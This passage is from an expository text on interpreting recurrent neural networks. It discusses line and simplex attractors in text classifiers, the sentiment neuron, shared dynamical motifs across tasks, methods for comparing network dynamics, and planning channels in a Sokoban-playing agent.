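Aitken and colleagues tested this with an artificial language that had one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. With N classes, for N up to ten, N − 1 dimensions accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the network's state. In networks trained on real news stories, the states formed a rough triangle for three topics and a rough tetrahedron for four, and words such as "football" moved the state toward the corner for their topic.

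The shape of the attractor varied with the task. Networks that predicted one to five stars used a plane, in which one direction roughly tracked how positive a word was and another tracked how strong it was. Such a network distinguishes one "horrible" from several uses of "poor", and it treats "okay" as evidence for three stars. When a text could have two emotion labels at once, the attractor resembled a square, because the network had to make two independent decisions.

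The researchers could predict these shapes without looking inside the network by counting how often each word appeared in each class, which helps explain why the network has the attractor it does. A defender of replacement can reply that word counts are facts about the training data, so using them does not require saying what the states represent. But the data alone do not determine the shape. The number of dimensions could fall with a stronger penalty on large weights or rise with a weaker one.

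### Seven intents and three attractors

Intent detection means working out what a user wants from a request, such as to play music or hear a weather forecast. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo tested the simplex prediction on SNIPS, a dataset with seven intents, in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024). They extended the work in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

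With seven intents, the predicted number of dimensions is six, but the networks often used fewer, depending on their type and size. In one comparison, the GRU and the simple network used four and the LSTM used five. The search for fixed points found a few separate attractors and saddles rather than the expected continuous simplex. One GRU with 16 units had only three attractors.

Yet the networks worked well. The final states for the requests formed seven compact clusters, one for each intent, and each cluster lay in the direction of the output weights for its intent.

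Fewer than six dimensions can be enough because the network only has to give the right intent the highest score. It could do this in two dimensions with seven clusters evenly spaced around a circle, if each set of output weights pointed at its own cluster. Six dimensions are necessary only if the network has to compare every possible mixture of evidence. A short request usually has one clear purpose, unlike a news story, which may mix several topics.

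Short requests may also explain how a network can distinguish the intents with only three attractors. "Play twenties on Groove Shark" is only five words long, so the network can answer before its state settles, as the food network did. If so, a long pause between the request and the answer should let the state drift toward one of the three attractors, and the GRU would start to confuse some intents. Someone who knew only about the network's seven well-separated clusters would not predict this.

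The 2026 study also trained a GRU on ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which about 74 per cent concern flights. The GRU's overall accuracy was 93.7 per cent, but it failed completely on enquiries about meals, which had only six training examples. According to the study, such failures can occur because the states for an intent do not form a distinct cluster, or because they form one that the output weights do not point toward. Telling these causes apart depends more on where the states end up and what they should represent than on how they move.

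### The sentiment neuron

The best-known feature account of sentiment in a recurrent network comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017). They trained a 4,096-unit variant of the LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, usually one character, and it received no sentiment labels.

They then used the network's final states to classify reviews and noticed that the classification depended mostly on one unit. Across the IMDB reviews, this unit's values formed two groups, one mostly from positive reviews and the other mostly from negative ones. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

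The unit also affects what the network writes. The network generated positive reviews when Radford and colleagues held the unit at a positive value, and mostly negative reviews when they held it at a negative value. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

This is good evidence that the unit is a feature by Barez and colleagues' definition, since it both predicts sentiment and influences the output. But the experiment does not show how the network maintains the unit's value, because holding the value fixed at every step overrides the network's own updates to it. Changing the value once and then letting the network run would be more informative, because the effect should last only if the unit lies along a line attractor.

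Radford and colleagues give some reason to expect the unit's memory to fade. They describe the unit as tracking the local sentiment of a review, and they suspect that their network concentrates on the last few sentences of long documents. To match the memory of the 2019 LSTM, the unit would need a time constant of 1,000 words, or between 5,000 and 6,000 bytes. The label "sentiment" could reasonably describe either a total over the whole review or an impression of its last few sentences.

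### What each account predicts

In the networks trained to classify sentiment, the feature and the line attractor are the same direction in state space, as they were for the pair of units that holds an average. Position along the line predicts the label, and moving the state along it changes the score. The single unit that Radford and colleagues found is also a direction, one that follows a single axis, but it is not known whether it lies along a line attractor.

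The feature account is better at predicting the effects of particular words. The Yelp vocabulary had about 90,000 words, and the rule that praise pushes the state up and criticism pushes it down covers most of those that matter. A dynamical account without content labels needs a measured push for each one. The content label also gives a reason to expect that a unit from a network trained on Amazon product reviews would sort film reviews by sentiment, while a time constant gives no reason to expect this.

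The dynamical account explains why the running total of sentiment persists and how each word updates it. It predicts that early words count slightly less as the total fades, that "not" soon loses its effect, and that adding blank inputs to the end of a review can change the score. Knowing that a direction in the network's state represents sentiment is not enough to infer any of this.

The researchers called the line's direction sentiment because of the words that moved the state along it and the labels that the network had learned to predict. The dynamics alone do not determine this interpretation. A network that sorted stories into sport and politics could have the same line, with the same time constant, but the state's position along it would have nothing to do with opinions.

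Even then, it is uncertain exactly what position on the line represents. "Great, another hour waiting for cold soup" might push the state in the positive direction. This is an error if position represents the customer's opinion, but not if it represents the balance of positive and negative words. The equations for the line are the same under both interpretations, but Bechtel's account favours the customer's opinion, because training kept the weights that predicted customers' ratings.

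## Dynamics shared across tasks and across networks

A network that adds up evidence about moving dots and a network that adds up the opinions in a review both use line attractors, although their tasks have little else in common. Dynamical structures like these might therefore be natural units for explaining recurrent networks. Researchers have trained one network on many tasks to see whether it reuses the same dynamics, and many networks on one task to see whether their dynamics match.

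### One network and fifteen tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 related tasks. When they silenced certain groups of units, the network got worse only at the tasks that involved a particular computation. They left open why the damage was selective. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained similar networks on 15 tasks and looked for the answer in the networks' fixed points.

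In each trial, the network receives one or two stimuli, each with an angle and a strength, and responds by pointing in a direction. A fixation input indicates when to hold still, and one of 15 rule inputs indicates the task. In MemoryPro, the network receives an angle and, after a delay, points in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it points in the opposite direction. Other tasks require it to respond at once, to compare the strengths of two stimuli, or to judge whether two angles lie in the same half of the circle.

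Apart from noise, the inputs change only when a trial moves from one period to the next, for example from stimulus to delay, so the network's fixed points stay the same within each period. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which provides test cases for methods of analysing neural dynamics, includes the same 15 tasks and notes that these steady inputs suit fixed-point analysis.

Driscoll and colleagues use the term dynamical motif for the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out a computation under a given input. Examples are an attractor that holds a memory and a decision boundary that separates two categories.

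### A ring that several tasks use

In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the motif for the delay is a ring attractor. This is a line attractor whose ends join, so it can hold an angle. When the fixation input switches off, the ring tilts in state space and the network's output points in the remembered direction.

A simplified version shows why tilting is enough. Suppose the state has four coordinates and the output weights read only the last two. During the delay, the ring consists of the points (cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0), so the output is zero whatever the angle θ. If the ring then tilts by β, its points become

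(cos β cos θ, cos β sin θ, sin β cos θ, sin β sin θ)

and the output is sin β × (cos θ, sin θ). This points in direction θ, and it grows as the ring tilts further.

Driscoll and colleagues checked whether the delay and the response use the same ring by blending the inputs for the two periods in 20 steps and searching for fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly from one position to the other without disappearing. They used the same test to compare tasks, blending the rule inputs instead.

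Some networks pass the test very easily. The single unit with w = 0.5 has one attractor under every constant input, so it would appear to share that attractor between any two tasks. In the 15-task networks, however, some pairs of tasks failed. The relevant fixed point jumped to a different part of state space between DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response in the opposite direction, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response in the same direction. Even this jump does not rule out sharing, because the inputs were blended along only one path, and the fixed point might have moved smoothly along another.

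A network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti uses the same ring for both tasks. While the stimulus is on, the network has two attractors with an unstable fixed point between them. The rule input shifts the unstable point so that the state moves to one attractor in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti. The state then moves to a place on the ring that holds the direction of the coming response rather than the direction of the stimulus, so a stimulus at 30° in MemoryAnti ends up in the same place as a stimulus at 210° in MemoryPro.

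In the 15-task networks, several tasks that require remembering an angle share a ring. The two category tasks share a pair of attractors that store only the category, and tasks that require remembering a stimulus's strength use a plane attractor. Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, and found that these still shared motifs, although they had expected that larger networks might have less need to share.

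### Damaging motifs and reusing them

To find the units responsible for each motif, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in every period of every task and grouped units with similar profiles. They then silenced one group at a time.

Silencing one group impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points hardly moved during the stimulus, but during the response the ring no longer tilted far enough to drive the output. Silencing another group impaired tasks that required the opposite direction and barely changed the fixed points for tasks that required the same direction. This explains the selective damage that Yang and colleagues saw, because damaging a motif impairs the tasks that use it. However, the detailed examples all come from one network, and the boundaries between groups depend on a threshold that the researchers call arbitrary.

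These groups were separate sets of units in networks whose units could have only positive outputs. In networks with tanh units, the tasks fell into similar clusters, but the motifs did not line up with individual units, which is also often true of features.

The strongest evidence for motifs comes from how networks learn a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze all the weights, and then trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti. In a network of 256 units, this adjusts 256 numbers and leaves more than 65,000 recurrent weights unchanged. The networks learned the task quickly. The rule input, like the cue in the network that selects evidence, is a constant input that can change the dynamics without changing any recurrent weights.

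Networks that had learned only DelayAnti and MemoryPro did about as well, because those two tasks contain the motifs that MemoryAnti needs. Networks that had learned DelayPro and MemoryPro, and so had never reversed an angle, learned MemoryAnti slowly and with mixed success. They reused the memory ring but had to form a new motif for the reversal. The two tasks about whether a pair of stimuli match had their own motifs, and networks learned them less well through a new rule input alone than through training all the weights.

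### Pieces of dynamics in place of features

Dividing a network into motifs decomposes it, as dividing it into features and circuits does, but the parts are pieces of dynamics, such as a ring that holds an angle or a boundary that pushes states apart. The lesions show that researchers can damage and reuse parts of a network separately even though every unit can affect every other. Van Gelder emphasised a similar interaction in the governor, whose parts all act on each other at once.

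The learning experiment shows what the decomposition into motifs adds to a list of features. A network trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro already distinguishes the stimulus angle and the response direction, which is all the content that MemoryAnti involves, so a list of those features would give no reason to expect slow learning. A list of motifs would give one, because the network lacks the motif that reverses an angle. A list of circuits would also give one if it included a circuit that reverses angles, so motifs are closer to circuits than to features.

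Explanations based on motifs also need content. To predict that MemoryAnti would benefit from DelayAnti, the researchers had to know that both tasks require a response opposite to the stimulus, which is a fact about what the angles mean in those tasks.

### Mapping reuse without fixed points

Searching for fixed points is laborious, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that it may not work well for tasks with continuously changing inputs. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, maps reuse by calculating how small pushes spread through a network. If J_t is the Jacobian at step t, then a push at step s affects the state at a later step t through the product

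P = J_{t−1} J_{t−2} … J_s

The Green's operator collects these products for every pair of steps. If perturbations spread in the same way during two tasks, the network probably uses the same computation for both.

Hazelden gives a small example to show that recorded activity does not reveal this. With illustrative numbers, suppose two networks each have coordinates x and y. The next state is (0.9x + 0.5y, 0.8y) in the first network and (0.9x, 0.8y) in the second. Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, and both follow the same path from (1, 0). But adding 1 to y raises x by about 1.1 after three steps in the first network and has no effect on x in the second.

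On a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks, Hazelden tested how well several measures recovered the motifs already known. The score is the chance that a measure rates a pair with a shared motif as more alike than a pair without one:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Variation of each unit with the stimulus | 0.941 |
| Green's operator | 0.920 |
| Covariance of the activity | 0.852 |
| Local growth and shrinkage | 0.785 |

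The top-scoring measure is the kind that Driscoll and colleagues used, which gives it an advantage in recovering their motifs. Much of the Green's operator's score also reflects timing, since it was still 0.812 when Hazelden shuffled the motif labels but kept track of the trial period. The new method therefore doesn't detect motifs better, and Hazelden presents it as a complement.

Before training, almost none of the effect of pushes lasted long in either ReactPro or MemoryPro. After training, the long-lasting share was about 2 per cent in ReactPro and 35 per cent in MemoryPro, as expected if only MemoryPro requires holding an angle through a delay.

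*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) examines how motifs arise. It studies bifurcations, the moments in training when a change in the weights creates fixed points or changes their stability. Near a bifurcation, disturbances die away slowly, so a tiny change in the weights can have a large effect on the state many steps later. Learning then proceeds mostly along one or two directions. Tasks that benefit from movement in those directions improve suddenly, while others may stall or get worse. This could help explain why networks are slow to form a new motif but quick to reuse an old one, since reuse requires no bifurcation.

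### One task and thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, reversed the design by training many networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, sine-wave generation, and adding up whichever of two inputs a cue selects. They combined four architectures (a simple recurrent network and three gated ones), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starting points, for 2,880 networks per task.

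They compared the networks in two ways, the first of which was by geometry, or how the states are arranged in space. They gave two networks the same inputs, kept the directions containing most of the variation in each, and found the linear combinations of units in one network that correlated most highly with combinations in the other. This method is called singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). The distance between two networks is one minus the average correlation.

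The other comparison is of how the fixed points are connected. For the flip-flop, the researchers started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it reached. This gives a graph with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. Comparing the graphs does not depend on where the points are in state space.

The flip-flop networks clustered by architecture and activation function when compared by geometry, but their graphs were much more alike, with the familiar cube of attractors and saddles. The sine-wave networks also differed in geometry but shared the same basic dynamics, rotating around one fixed point for each frequency as Sussillo and Barak's network did.

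Geometry was sometimes a very poor guide to whether networks worked alike. In one comparison on the cue task, a trained tanh network was geometrically closer to two untrained networks than to a trained network with a different activation function. This is probably because the activation function affects the shape of the activity whatever the network computes. For instance, tanh units can have negative outputs, unlike rectified units.

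These results suggest that networks resemble each other more in their dynamics than in their geometry. A claim about attractors and saddles is therefore more likely to hold across architectures than a claim about the exact arrangement of activity, which may be true of only one. If the same holds for brains, a trained network could have the same dynamics as an animal's cortex even though its units are nothing like neurons.

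The similarity of the dynamics has limits. On the cue task, the arrangement of the line attractors clustered by activation function. Gated networks spread the running total over many eigenvalues near 1, while the simple networks used a single one. The graphs leave out distances, so some of the agreement comes from the coarser description. The researchers also had to discard networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10 per cent of those trained on the flip-flop.

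The comparison also used content. A cube can be laid over another cube in 48 ways, counting reflections, so the researchers had to decide which corner of one network's cube corresponds to which corner of another's. They ordered the fixed points by their outputs, which amounts to matching them by the bits they store. One could compare unlabelled graphs instead, but that is a hard problem in general.

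### Networks with different attractors

Other studies have found networks that solve the same task with different dynamics. For example, the flip-flop networks that Smith and colleagues trained together with linear copies had no saddles. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports qualitatively different solutions even among networks with identical settings, and sorts them into a few types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* also finds several internal structures for one task, and recommends checking any proposed mechanism across independent training runs.

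*Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* shows that such differences can affect which changes in its environment a network copes with. Networks first learned either to track their position or to remember the last wall they had met. Only their output weights were then trained to find a reward in a square room. Networks that tracked position developed approximate plane attractors and did better when obstacles appeared in new places. Networks that remembered walls had four separate attractors, one for each wall, and did better when the room was stretched. Some untrained networks with no clear attractors still performed reasonably well. The task of finding the reward therefore did not determine which attractors a network had.

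### Comparing dynamics directly

Comparing graphs of fixed points works only if networks have the same number of them. Ostrow and colleagues introduced a more general method in 2023, called dynamical similarity analysis or DSA. It works as follows:

1. Record the activity of both networks over time and express each recording in a space with more dimensions, where a linear rule can better approximate nonlinear dynamics.
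2. For each network, find the matrix A that best predicts the next state from the current one.
3. Rotate or reflect one network's coordinates to make the two matrices match as closely as possible. The remaining difference is the distance between the networks.

As a formula, the distance is

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

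Two networks could each store an angle as a point on a circle, with the point staying still in the first network and moving 10° around the circle at every step in the second. At any single moment, the possible points form the same circle in both, so comparing their geometry at that moment shows no difference. DSA distinguishes the networks because A is the identity matrix for the first and a 10° rotation for the second. No choice of C can make these matrices equal, and the DSA distance is about 0.25.

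Two networks can also be similar under DSA when their geometries differ. If one network stores the angle on a circle and another on a crumpled loop, no linear map fits one onto the other well. But if the stored state doesn't change over time in either network, A is the identity matrix for both, and the DSA distance is zero as long as the two matrices have the same number of dimensions.

DSA works from recorded activity, so it can miss differences that would appear if the networks were disturbed. Given only the path from (1, 0), it could not distinguish Hazelden's two small networks, because they follow that path identically. The recordings must include enough different starting points or disturbances to show how the networks respond.

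### How much solutions vary

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used DSA to measure solution degeneracy, the extent to which networks that perform a task equally well differ internally. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: the flip-flop, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses across a delay, and tracking position from velocity. In each condition they compared 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

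They measured variation in dynamics by the average DSA distance between pairs of networks. For the weights, they renumbered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and measured the difference that remained. For behaviour, they tested the networks under unfamiliar conditions, such as trials twice as long, and measured how widely the networks' errors varied.

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike. For example, the dynamics varied less among networks that stored more bits or compared pulses across a longer delay. This supports what Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle, which holds that the more a task demands, the fewer ways there are to do it. But the networks' weights became less alike. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on harder tasks moves the weights further from their random starting values, so the weights of different networks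 end up further apart.

Larger networks were more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour, and so were networks trained with constraints on their structure. Large networks trained on demanding tasks are therefore better for finding a mechanism that most networks share, while smaller networks trained on easier tasks might be better for modelling differences between individual animals. DSA distances depend on the method's settings, and the researchers chose these separately for each task, so the results do not show which of the four tasks allows the most variety.

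The study also measured geometry with SVCCA. The changes that made dynamics more alike did not affect geometry in the same way, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

### Solutions that ordinary training passes over

All these measurements cover only the solutions that training finds. Training tends to produce simple solutions with few attractors, which is called simplicity bias. If the bias is strong, thousands of networks may share a solution because of how researchers train them rather than because the task requires that solution. Pagan and colleagues, for instance, found that a large population of networks trained on a cue task occupied only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with the neural recordings.

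Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, devised a way to find alternative solutions to a task. They train a reference network, then train a second network on the same task and penalize it if a linear map can predict the reference network's activity from the second network's activity. They can then train a third network with penalties for resembling either of the first two. The penalty excludes activity that drives the output, since any two networks that solve the task must share it.

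The penalty measures how well the new network predicts the reference network, so it detects a copy of the old solution even when the new network also contains unrelated activity. If the penalty measured prediction in the other direction, the new network could keep the copy and lower the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity that is hard to predict.

Ordinary training, with four scales of starting weights and ten random starts for each, kept producing the familiar solutions. The first alternative network for each task was different:

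| Task | Ordinary networks | Alternative network |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the cued input | A line attractor for each cue | Oscillations around unstable fixed points |
| Store three bits | Eight attractors joined by saddles | Oscillations, with no attractor for any memory |
| Remember an angle | A ring attractor | A memory that rotates during the delay |

DSA confirmed that the alternatives differed from the ordinary networks by far more than those differed from each other.

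The ordinary networks usually performed better under the training conditions, and the alternative flip-flop networks made small but visible errors. The familiar attractors may therefore be common partly because they work well. But the network with the rotating memory outperformed the ordinary ones when the delay was long and the input very noisy, so it was not just a worse version of the same solution.

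A later paper helps to explain why training prefers attractors. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, consider a linear network that receives a pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay τ. In the simplest solution, the network holds the pulse along one direction with a recurrent weight α. The memory decays at the rate 1 − α, so the input weight has to be e^{(1−α)τ} to make up for the loss. The sum of the squared weights is

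α² + e^{2(1−α)τ}

For a delay of 5, this is about 149 if α is 0.5, 3.5 if α is 0.9, and almost 2 as α approaches 1. At α = 1 the memory no longer decays, so the direction is a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan prove that the line attractor is the solution with the smallest weights for any delay of at least 1. They also show that gradient descent from small starting weights leads to a similar one-dimensional solution.

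A line attractor also wastes activity, which continues at full strength throughout the delay and long after the answer. If the aim is to minimise activity instead, the best networks pass the pulse through a long chain of patterns that amplifies it just in time for the answer. These networks need large weights and are very sensitive to noise. Since brains have to limit both activity and connections, they may not use the attractors found in trained networks.

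The alternative networks have different dynamics from the ordinary ones, but they have to retain the same information. A defender of representation can therefore say that all the solutions share the same content, but a dynamicist can answer that this only restates the task.

The alternative networks are also difficult to explain if features are treated as fixed directions. In one, a linear decoder could not reliably identify the cue, but a nonlinear one could. In the network with the rotating memory, the direction that encodes the angle turns during the delay, so a probe fitted at one moment would give the wrong angle later unless it corrected for the rotation.

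## A Sokoban-playing network explained by features and circuits

Researchers explained most of the networks discussed so far through their dynamics, and described what the networks represent by labeling axes and attractors. For a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers instead began by asking what its parts encode and how its weights act on that encoded information.

### The game and the agent

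In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent learns from rewards by trial and error, with no built-in model of the rules or procedure for searching through possible moves. Their architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a gated recurrent network whose state has the same layout as the board. The network updates every square from its neighbours using small sets of weights, called kernels, that are the same for all squares. The usual version has three layers with 32 channels each. A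 channel has one value for each square, so one can view it as a map of the board.

The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. If f is one run (a "tick"), s is the previous state and i is the encoded picture of the board, the new state is

s′ = f(f(f(s, i), i), i)

The state also carries over from one move to the next.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of the standard test levels, compared with 96 per cent for a large network without recurrence. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start of a level, its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. They took this as a sign of planning, but they defined planning by behaviour, without specifying what happens inside the network.

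### Reading a plan from the network's state

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in a DRC agent's state using two labels for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never".

They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 values at a single square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had computed something that is not easy to extract from the board. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores information about a square at that square.

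Together, the decoded labels trace routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a direct route appears first, turns out to be blocked, and is replaced by a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

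To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to a square at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 per cent for random vectors of similar size. This shows that the plan steers the agent. It doesn't show that an altered plan would last by itself, because the researchers kept adding the "never" vectors at every step.

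Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested it on harder levels. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps ahead. Editing the state along this probe's directions changed the next push as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked without an obvious deadlock in 82.5 per cent of cases. The probe for the agent's own direction was also fairly accurate, but edits using it succeeded in only 7.1 per cent of cases by the first measure and 20.7 per cent by the second. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well from a direction that has little influence on that behaviour.

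### Channels that hold future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the same network by hand. In a "box right" channel, for example, strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They also tested some groups by editing the channels to make the agent take a different action:

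| Channels | Number | Edits that worked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Future box pushes | 20 | 86.3 |
| Future agent moves | 10 | 53.2 |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9 |
| Next action, on every square | 4 | 99.7 |
| Several directions combined | 29 | – |
| Targets, boxes or agent | 8 | – |
| No label found | 21 | – |

The agent-move channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. They still do much better than the earlier probe for agent moves. The researchers think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

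The first two groups and the combined channels make up 59 "path channels". To test whether these hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The number of channels erased therefore does not fully explain the difference.

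Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push while the short-term channel stores the earlier one. Once the earlier push is over, the later one moves to the short-term channel.

### Weights that extend a path

Because single channels hold the plan, the kernels between them show how the network builds it:

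1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels on squares near the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Extension kernels spread this activation one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. Weaker kernels let the path turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The extension kernels spread that too, which erases the blocked end of a path and lets an alternative grow.
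4. On each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other until one remains.

The researchers tested the third and fourth steps by intervening. They took cases from 512 levels where part of a plan was about to disappear next to a negative square, and made the negative value positive. The plan then survived in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. In a level with two equally good routes, they deleted the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active.

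This is a circuit in the sense used for language models, once one unrolls the network in time. Training also seems to find this solution reliably, since four more networks trained from different random starts developed similar channels and kernels. But the explanation does not account for when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen route.

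The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not produce several plans and select the one with the highest value. The later study found competing partial routes and a mechanism that selects the more strongly activated one. Whether this is search depends on whether activation counts as a measure of value. The agent receives a small penalty for every step, so a good measure of value should track the length of a route, and activation does not.

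### What a dynamical description adds

The competition between directions has a simple dynamical description. Let x and y be the activations of the "down" and "right" channels on one square, and suppose that

x′ = −x + tanh(x) − 0.5 tanh(y) + 0.2

with the same rule for y after swapping x and y. There is a fixed point where both are about 0.38. It is a saddle, with an eigenvalue of about −0.57 for changes that raise or lower both activations equally and 0.30 for changes in the difference between them. A slight advantage for "down" therefore grows until the state settles near (1.49, −1.02). An equally slight advantage for "right" leads to the mirror image. Without the −0.5 terms, both activations settle at about 0.93, as when the researchers deleted the kernels.

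Dynamics also explain why the network fails on large boards. Its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares, though it had learned the right way to extend them. For example, if each update multiplies a square's activation by 0.4 and adds half the activation of the previous square on the path, each square settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 83 per cent, of the activation of the one before. Fifteen squares along, only about 6 per cent of the starting square's activation is left. Multiplying both weights by 1.2 raises the ratio to about 1.15, so the activation no longer fades along the path, and the squashing function keeps it from growing without limit.

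The real network behaves similarly. It solved simple zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares, but multiplying its recurrent kernels by 1.2 extended this to 25 by 25. At a factor of 1.4, on a 40-by-40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed rapidly and randomly. The channels have the same labels in all three cases, so the labels don't predict these differences.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the network chooses a route by its length or by how soon it connects. In ordinary play, the network usually picks the shorter path. But if paths grow a few squares per tick and the first complete one suppresses its rivals, the network should pick whichever path connects first. The researchers gave it two partly built routes, of 13 and 7 moves. With two squares missing from each, the longer route won because it arrived with stronger activation. With three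 squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the shorter one won. A preference for short paths therefore describes the agent's usual behavior but doesn't predict the first result.

The researchers made that prediction from the kernels rather than from fixed points, which shows how closely circuits and dynamics are related in this network. A kernel that copies activation to the next square is part of both the circuit and the rule that updates the network's state.

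The time the plan needs to settle affects how the agent behaves. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward. Making it wait six steps beforehand removed about three quarters of these circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The walking itself therefore seems to matter less than the extra updates. The 2026 paper *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* also finds that time can make up for having fewer layers. Its two-layer recurrent agent starts with less complete plans than a four-layer one but catches up over the next few moves.

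It is less certain that a finished plan is an attractor. When the researchers stopped pushing the network toward a poor plan, it usually formed a better one, and when two routes were equally good, they could lock it into either. However, they had edited only one square, so the old plan may have survived on the others and taken over again. Success also fell slightly when the agent waited for more than 16 steps, which would be odd if the state settled at a good plan. Searching for fixed points would help answer the question. The state is large, at 19,200 dimensions, but the input stays constant while the agent waits, as the method requires.

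This description of the dynamics does not explain why the settled pattern is a plan. Without labels for what the activity represents, we can say that it spreads from several places, that some of it dies out, and that the strongest pattern remains. To explain why the agent solves the puzzle, we have to add that the pattern's squares match squares on the board, that each channel matches a direction of movement, and that negative values fall where a box cannot go.

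The plan is also a better candidate for a representation than most states in the earlier cases. Like the groove in Ramsey's second car, it guides the agent because it has the same shape as the route. It is about moves the agent has not yet made, and it can be wrong, as when an unfinished plan leads through a wall. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent without recurrence. That agent can still be described in terms of boxes, squares and directions, but an explanation based on settling over many updates would have to change.

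### Sequences stored by size

The Sokoban plan suits feature analysis unusually well because single channels correspond to single directions of movement. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found networks in which this kind of analysis fails. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. All sizes learned the task, and the smallest got 95 per cent of sequences exactly right.

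The large networks used a separate set of directions in state space for each position in the sequence, as one would expect. The small ones used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded the symbol's position by the size of the vector along that direction. The researchers call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

For example, a network with two units could represent the symbol A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), and store the first symbol of a sequence at full size and the second at 0.4 of its size. It would then store the sequence AB as (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.4). To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol with the larger coordinate, which is A. That output becomes the next input, and the network subtracts it at full size. This leaves (0, 0.4), so the next output is B.

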